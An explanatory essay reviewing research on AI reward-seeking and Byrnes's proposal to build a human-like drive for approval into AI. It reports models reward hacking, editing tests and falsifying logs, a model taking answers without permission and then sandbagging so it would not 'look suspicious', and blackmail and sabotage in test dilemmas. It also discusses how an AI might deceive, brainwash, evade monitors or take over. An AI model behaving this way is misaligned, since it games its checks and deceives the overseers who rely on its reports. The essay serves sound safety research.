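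Reward hacking and reward-seeking can still occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model will behave well if it thinks good behaviour will score highly.

These results are good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on its grader, as Cotra expected. They don't show that reward is the model's main goal. A late o3 checkpoint comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose a striking example, but in their tests for such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of cases.

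The study follows only one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and its checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on false documents may change more than the intended belief. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, so the results bear only indirectly on training with human approval.

The method also cannot separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. A model that seeks high scores for their own sake and one that seeks them to avoid retraining would both switch to comprehensions. Researchers could tell them apart by changing what a model believes graders can do to its future and checking whether it still tries to please a grader it believes has no power over it.

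### Models that think about their graders

A simpler approach is to read a model's written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on "metagaming", its name for reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. For example, a model given the task of filling in a mine's safety log might reason about how someone will score its answer. Metagaming increased during o3's capability training, even on tasks where the reasoning did not get longer. On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

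Later safety training had uneven effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz where a high score has bad consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log test, bad behaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

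Metagaming is not the same as reward-seeking, because a model that thinks about its grader may go on to ignore it. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI uncritically. The trained model's reasoning rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others. Instead of training the model, they also tried having another model rewrite its instructions to raise the reward. The new instructions described the trick openly, and deleting those passages reduced the sycophancy. Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks that need no step-by-step reasoning, so reading a model's reasoning may work better on harder tasks.

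Developers have also begun to look inside their models. Højmark and colleagues summarise three system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, from April to June 2026:

- A preview version of Claude Mythos got hold of a task's correct answers without permission. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
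- Claude Fable 5 had different internal patterns for tasks that were easy to exploit and tasks that were not, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

The Fable 5 result is the most informative because it shows that the representation of the grader affects what the model does. But Anthropic reported that the changes were mostly in style and presentation, with no severe increase in bad behaviour. Much of what models learn from graders may be as harmless as a preference for comprehensions.

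### What models read about reward hacking

Turner's account suggests that a system is more likely to become a reward-seeker if it already thinks about reward, because training can then strengthen those thoughts. A language model can get such thoughts from what it reads.

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, wrote two large sets of invented documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one in which Claude often hacked its rewards and one in which it never did. The documents discussed reward hacking but gave no examples for a model to copy. The researchers trained models on one of the sets, then tested them on tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat.

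| Their most capable model | Responses with reward hacking | Reasoning about getting reward |
|---|---|---|
| No extra documents | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Documents in which Claude hacks | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Documents in which Claude never hacks | 3.5% | 2.2% |

In the last row, surprisingly, the model cheated less but reasoned about reward more. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents that described following the user's wishes as the best way to get reward. Such documents can evidently improve a model's behaviour while giving it a worse reason to behave well.

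Realistic later training removed the most harmful effects, including attempts to overwrite the code that scored the model, though small increases in reward hacking and flattery sometimes remained. In a separate experiment, the researchers first gave models training that left very little reward-seeking, then trained them in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. Models that had earlier been trained on documents saying that Claude hacks showed substantially more reward-seeking afterwards, so the documents still influenced what the models learned later. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on the subject than a model's training data would normally contain.

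### When cheating spreads

Training that rewards cheating can also affect behaviour in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as showing that models rewarded for unintended behaviour can later misbehave more widely. In Denison and colleagues' earlier experiment, the cheating spread to reward tampering.

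Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task properly. For example, when a model edits a test to make its program pass, it can tell that its developers wanted a working program. Rewarding the edit reinforces pleasing the grader against the developers' wishes, and the model may make similar choices elsewhere.

If this explanation is right, telling the model that the cheat is allowed should help. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, developers reword the task's instructions during training to say, for example, that passing the tests by any means is fine. The model may still learn to edit the tests, but it is no longer disobeying anyone when it does.

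MacDiarmid and colleagues were among those who tested this. Højmark and colleagues say the method reduces the conflict between what developers want and what they reward, and partly prevents the misbehaviour from spreading. But Dubiński and colleagues warned in 2026 that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until something triggers it. The new instructions may also draw a model's attention to the grader in tasks where it would otherwise have ignored it.

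A model can think about its grader without misbehaving more widely. When OpenAI ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3's capability training, it found no misaligned answers, even though metagaming had become common. Successful reward hacking was very rare in that part of the training. This fits the idea that misconduct spreads when training rewards a model for cheating, not merely when the model becomes aware of its grader.

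### Teaching reasons instead of test answers

If a model's main goal is to please its grader, training it on examples of good behaviour may only teach it what graders check. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far different kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations, though it did not measure reward-seeking.

In fictional dilemmas where an AI could advance its goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

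Examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice worked even better. About 3 million tokens of these brought the rate close to zero, while it took about 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the test to do as well. The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

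The advice also carried over better to a broader set of alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Training on cases that resemble a test can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

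A reward-seeker would produce this pattern, but so would a model that had learned a narrow lesson. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original blackmail mostly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted largely of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on how AIs behave in stories it had read. In one experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In other runs, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour.

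Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it. A model that has learned good reasons for honesty will still adapt to a grader that rewards dishonesty, so they say developers also need to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

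## Building in a human-like desire for approval

People also learn from approval, but most do not grow up to pursue it ruthlessly. Byrnes, who analysed the reward button, attributes this to a drive in the human brain that he calls Approval Reward. He has been asking whether designers could build something like it into a future AI that learns the way brains do.

"Reward" here means a brain signal that makes the thoughts just before it more appealing. Eating when hungry produces a positive signal, and pain a negative one. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes writes that Approval Reward is strongest when you and another person are paying attention to each other. You feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. You then come to feel the same way when she is absent and you only imagine what she would think.

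### The proposed circuit

Byrnes describes the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix the circuits of the steering part, which sends out the rewards. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses this division and predicts that it will be useful for AI safety.

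The puzzle is how the steering part could know that a colleague has just paid you a compliment. In the cortex, a compliment is a learned pattern of activity, which no gene could have labelled in advance. Byrnes suggests the following steps:

1. Hard-wired detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact. They switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person".
2. Predictors learn which thoughts go with that signal and can then switch it on themselves, even when nobody is there.
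3. The signal briefly cuts off your attention to your own bodily feelings. Any feeling that your cortex represents in that fraction of a second is one it associates with the other person.
4. More predictors, which learned to recognise pleasure and displeasure from your own experience, pass that feeling to the steering part as an estimate of how she feels.
5. The steering part turns the estimate into reward. It reverses the sign if you see her as an enemy, and makes the reward larger if the encounter feels important.

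The reward is roughly F × A × P, where F is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, A is how worked up the encounter makes you, and P is how pleased the other person seems. If P is 0.5, a manager who makes you nervous (A = 0.8) gives you a reward of 0.4, a neighbour (A = 0.2) gives you 0.1, and a rival who makes you as nervous as the manager gives you −0.4.

The circuit rewards you for a friend's happiness, whatever its cause, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. It also produces a wish for approval, because it reacts strongly when she looks you in the eye or calls your name, and at those moments she is usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want her to feel good about you in particular.

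The evidence gets thinner as the steps go on.

| Part of the account | Support for it | Byrnes's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Innate reactions to one's own species | Nearly all animals have them, for example in mating and parenting | Very high |
| Predictors that let a thought set off an innate reaction | People can fear a spider they have only heard about | Very high, though less so about where they are in the brain |
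| Reading another person's feelings through a brief shift of attention | Mostly an argument that it would solve the puzzle | Fairly high |
| The full circuit, with its friend-or-enemy setting | It fits everyday experience, but nobody has found the neurons | Speculative |

Rats will free other rats from restraints, but only those they are friendly towards. Byrnes accepts that something simpler than his theory, such as an inborn liking for happy squeaks, could explain this. In his theory, one circuit produces both kindness and the desire to be liked, so he also has to explain why some people are kind but care little about being liked. He answers that the difference depends on when a person's circuit tends to fire. This could be right, but it would fit almost any mixture of the two traits, so testing it would require measuring the circuit. The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*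 still describes the account as a sketch.

### Pride, norms and status

A drive that makes other people's good opinion rewarding would help explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and want status. Byrnes thinks status is one result of this drive, not its hidden purpose. Someone who brings a friend good news enjoys the friend's pleasure at that moment, whether or not it later raises their own standing.

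People follow norms for the same reason, but mainly the norms of those they admire. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

Pride is approval that people give themselves by imagining how they look to others. Byrnes guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. Pride also affects which of their own wishes people endorse. Someone whose friends admire long walks more than reading will regard a walk as what they really want and reading a novel as a lapse.

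Norm enforcement is harder to explain. Byrnes first suggested that people criticise liars so that their friends will associate them with honesty. A commenter pointed out that this works only if everyone already takes punishing liars as a sign of valuing honesty, so the desire for approval could sustain the practice but not start it. Byrnes replied that people get angry before any approval is involved. If Alice wants pizza and her sister keeps pushing for sushi, Alice gets angry for reasons unrelated to approval. Everyone learns that anger shows what a person cares about, and people can then win approval by getting angry at the right targets. The commenter found this plausible.

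### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the system does and what happens around it, such as a button press. Nearly all rewards in the reinforcement learning literature are behaviorist. Approval Reward also depends on what the person is thinking.

Suppose a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want its owner to notice it following rules, but not to mind breaking them in private.

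In a made-up example, an AI assistant loses 1 point for the effort of checking a source and 20 points if a user catches an unchecked one. If users catch one unchecked source in a hundred, skipping the check loses 0.2 points on average and saves 1, so the assistant learns to skip it. If a second reward, based on the assistant's thoughts, deducts 2 points whenever it decides to skip a check, skipping loses 2.2 points on average. Checking still loses only 1, so the assistant checks its sources even when nobody will look.

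*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses spiders to explain how a brain can react to something it only believes or imagines. A hard-wired detector can respond to the sight of a spider, but not to the fact that one is behind the sofa. If only the sight felt bad, you could solve the problem by closing your eyes. But the brain's predictors can also set off the reaction, so believing that a spider is nearby keeps feeling bad. A friend's disapproval can hurt in the same way when you only imagine it.

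The reward also arrives while the person is still considering what to do. In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes imagines someone who admires an honest mentor and could trick the mentor into praising them for honesty. The trick would please the mentor later, but the plan feels bad now because the person imagines the mentor being appalled by it. This is close to what Christiano wanted from approval-directed agents, which judge a plan by the overseer's present standards. Byrnes accepts, though, that other motives can outweigh this reward.

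### Why ruthlessness seems unnatural

Many AI safety researchers expect a powerful AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly. This sounds bizarre to other people, because hardly anyone they know behaves like that. Byrnes thinks the disagreement comes down to whether future AI will have something like Approval Reward.

An AI that plans well and wants only to cure cancer has a reason to resist anyone who would change its goal, because it is more likely to find a cure if it keeps wanting one. People, by contrast, judge their own wishes largely by what their friends would admire, so they are happy for their values to change if their friends admire open-mindedness. They also tend to back off when someone dislikes their help, because that person's displeasure feels bad.

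Byrnes explains long-term planning this way too. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never experienced the reward of being one. He argues that the student keeps going mostly because of pride in the plan today. When people can't see where the approval comes from, they get suspicious. If they are told that someone took a highly paid job to give the money away, they often assume that the person really wanted the salary.

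He estimates that about 99% of people care about norms for their own sake, which leaves enough honest police officers and judges to deal with the rest. A society of AIs without the drive would need rules that work even if every enforcer is willing to take bribes. The 99% is a guess, and the argument may understate the role of laws and self-interest. But countries with similar constitutions can have very different levels of corruption, which suggests laws alone are not enough.

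Whether an AI would have a human-like desire for approval depends on how people build it. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so they already show some approval-seeking behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether it will last as models become more powerful. An agent that learns mainly from reward would have the desire only if its programmers built it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

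Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to be of the second kind, because he doubts that language models can go far beyond what people already know. That doubt has become harder to defend now that language models solve open problems in mathematics. A commenter on his March 2026 post pointed to one solved by GPT-5.4 Pro. If language models remain the leading approach, it matters more whether habits learned from people survive later training. The grader's growing influence on o3's behaviour is a reason to doubt that they do.

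*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more hopeful. It suggests that people constantly simulate one another and feel good when they satisfy these simulated people, so an AI that gets better at simulating people may also become easier to align. Byrnes's spider argument counts against this, because a system that keeps learning will eventually lose a feeling if no reward backs it up.

### What could go wrong in a machine

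Byrnes himself has "strong concerns" about giving a powerful AI this drive, though he has no proof that it would fail.

An AI might be able to rewrite its own drives, which people can't easily do. It might not even need to, because it could instead change whose approval it imagines. One commenter had tried this, replacing the person they imagined judging them with a fictional character they chose. The commenter began to feel proud of selfish acts and was hardly affected by the deaths of people they loved. This is one person's account, but it shows how the safeguard could fail without any change to the brain's wiring. Another commenter pointed out that nothing corrects imagined approval when it drifts away from what is good. A third suggested that many copies of an AI might come to care about one another's approval instead of ours.

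An AI that wants real people to admire it also has a reason to deceive them or, if it is powerful enough, to brainwash them. Pride is safer in this respect, because someone who tries to live up to a cartoon character's standards has no reason to brainwash the character.

But pride may depend on some risk of exposure. Byrnes says that when tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him, and a far more capable AI might have no such fear. Yet he readily annoys people when he is sure he is right, so fear of disapproval can't be his whole motive. People with unchecked power often behave badly, though he thinks Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is only one politician, and his power had limits, so his example is weak evidence that such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power. Byrnes concludes that some could, but only if designers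 set them up the right way.

The drive also works with almost any norms. If the people an AI admires value ruthlessness, it will take pride in being ruthless. Designers could choose whom it admires, but they would have to choose people with good values.

The desire for approval also doesn't prevent flattery in people. Powerful people surround themselves with admirers, and even independent-minded people are tempted to please someone they look up to. People also avoid disapproval by dropping critical friends or deciding that a critic doesn't matter. An AI could learn these habits along with the good ones.

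*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours. They only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. The essay acknowledges that this leaves some old problems unsolved, such as an AI finding a harmful plan that its principles fail to forbid.

### Byrnes's assessment in 2026

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what reward he would give a hypothetical brain-like AI. Sympathy Reward alone might produce a system that straps everyone to a table and gives them heroin. He would add Approval Reward so that the AI also respected what people want, and leave out the drives behind spite. One commenter doubted that designers could separate friendliness from hostility cleanly, since the same processes probably produce both.

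Byrnes sees two ways for an AI to come to take pride in honesty. In the first, it admires an honest person and wants that person's approval. He distrusts this route because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest and wins the same approval. He prefers the second, which starts from something the AI likes for its own sake. A person who loves wine tends to admire wine experts, and then to take pride in becoming one. Similarly, an AI that hates being confused might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same.

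His favourite plan is to have such an AI study the dangers of superintelligent AI and tell people what it finds, however unwelcome. He writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he considers the alternatives worse. An assistant that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval may brainwash them. But people may ignore the truth-seeking AI's advice, and if the AI cares too much about the future, it may take over to protect that future.

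To build the drive, developers also need a reward that recognises human feelings among the AI's own concepts. Byrnes leans towards having researchers find and label these concepts inside the network. Developers must then choose whether to keep training the AI on the labels. If they do, it may eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the developers meant. If they stop, the AI's concepts will change as it learns, and the old training will lose its meaning. Byrnes leans towards continuing, as human societies do. But a system trained against a monitor may learn to evade it, a risk Farquhar and colleagues described with MONA.

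A commenter proposed instead using the risk-averse AIs that Thornley and MacAskill describe, which would cooperate for a small payment. Byrnes replied with an example in which someone else's rogue AI will destroy everyone unless people adopt a good plan. Suppose the risk-averse AI has a 50% chance of seizing control and dealing with the threat itself. If it gives honest advice and people reject it, it loses everything, so honest advice is better for it than rebelling only if people are more than 50% likely to listen. It could also collect its payment by telling them what they want to hear.

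The commenter agreed this was a flaw, but suggested letting the AI act without having to persuade anyone. Byrnes answered that such an AI could take whatever it wanted without risk. The commenter thought the AI would still have little reason to do so, since it could give itself the small amount it needed. This depends on whether training actually limited the AI's wants, which is also the uncertain part of Thornley and MacAskill's proposal.

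Byrnes next wants to study why some people become honest and others become flatterers. He suspects the difference depends largely on the strength of their inborn drives. If he could trace it, designers might know which drive strengths to copy in an AI. One reader warned him that there is little research linking personality to genes and brain circuits, so he may have to start almost from scratch.
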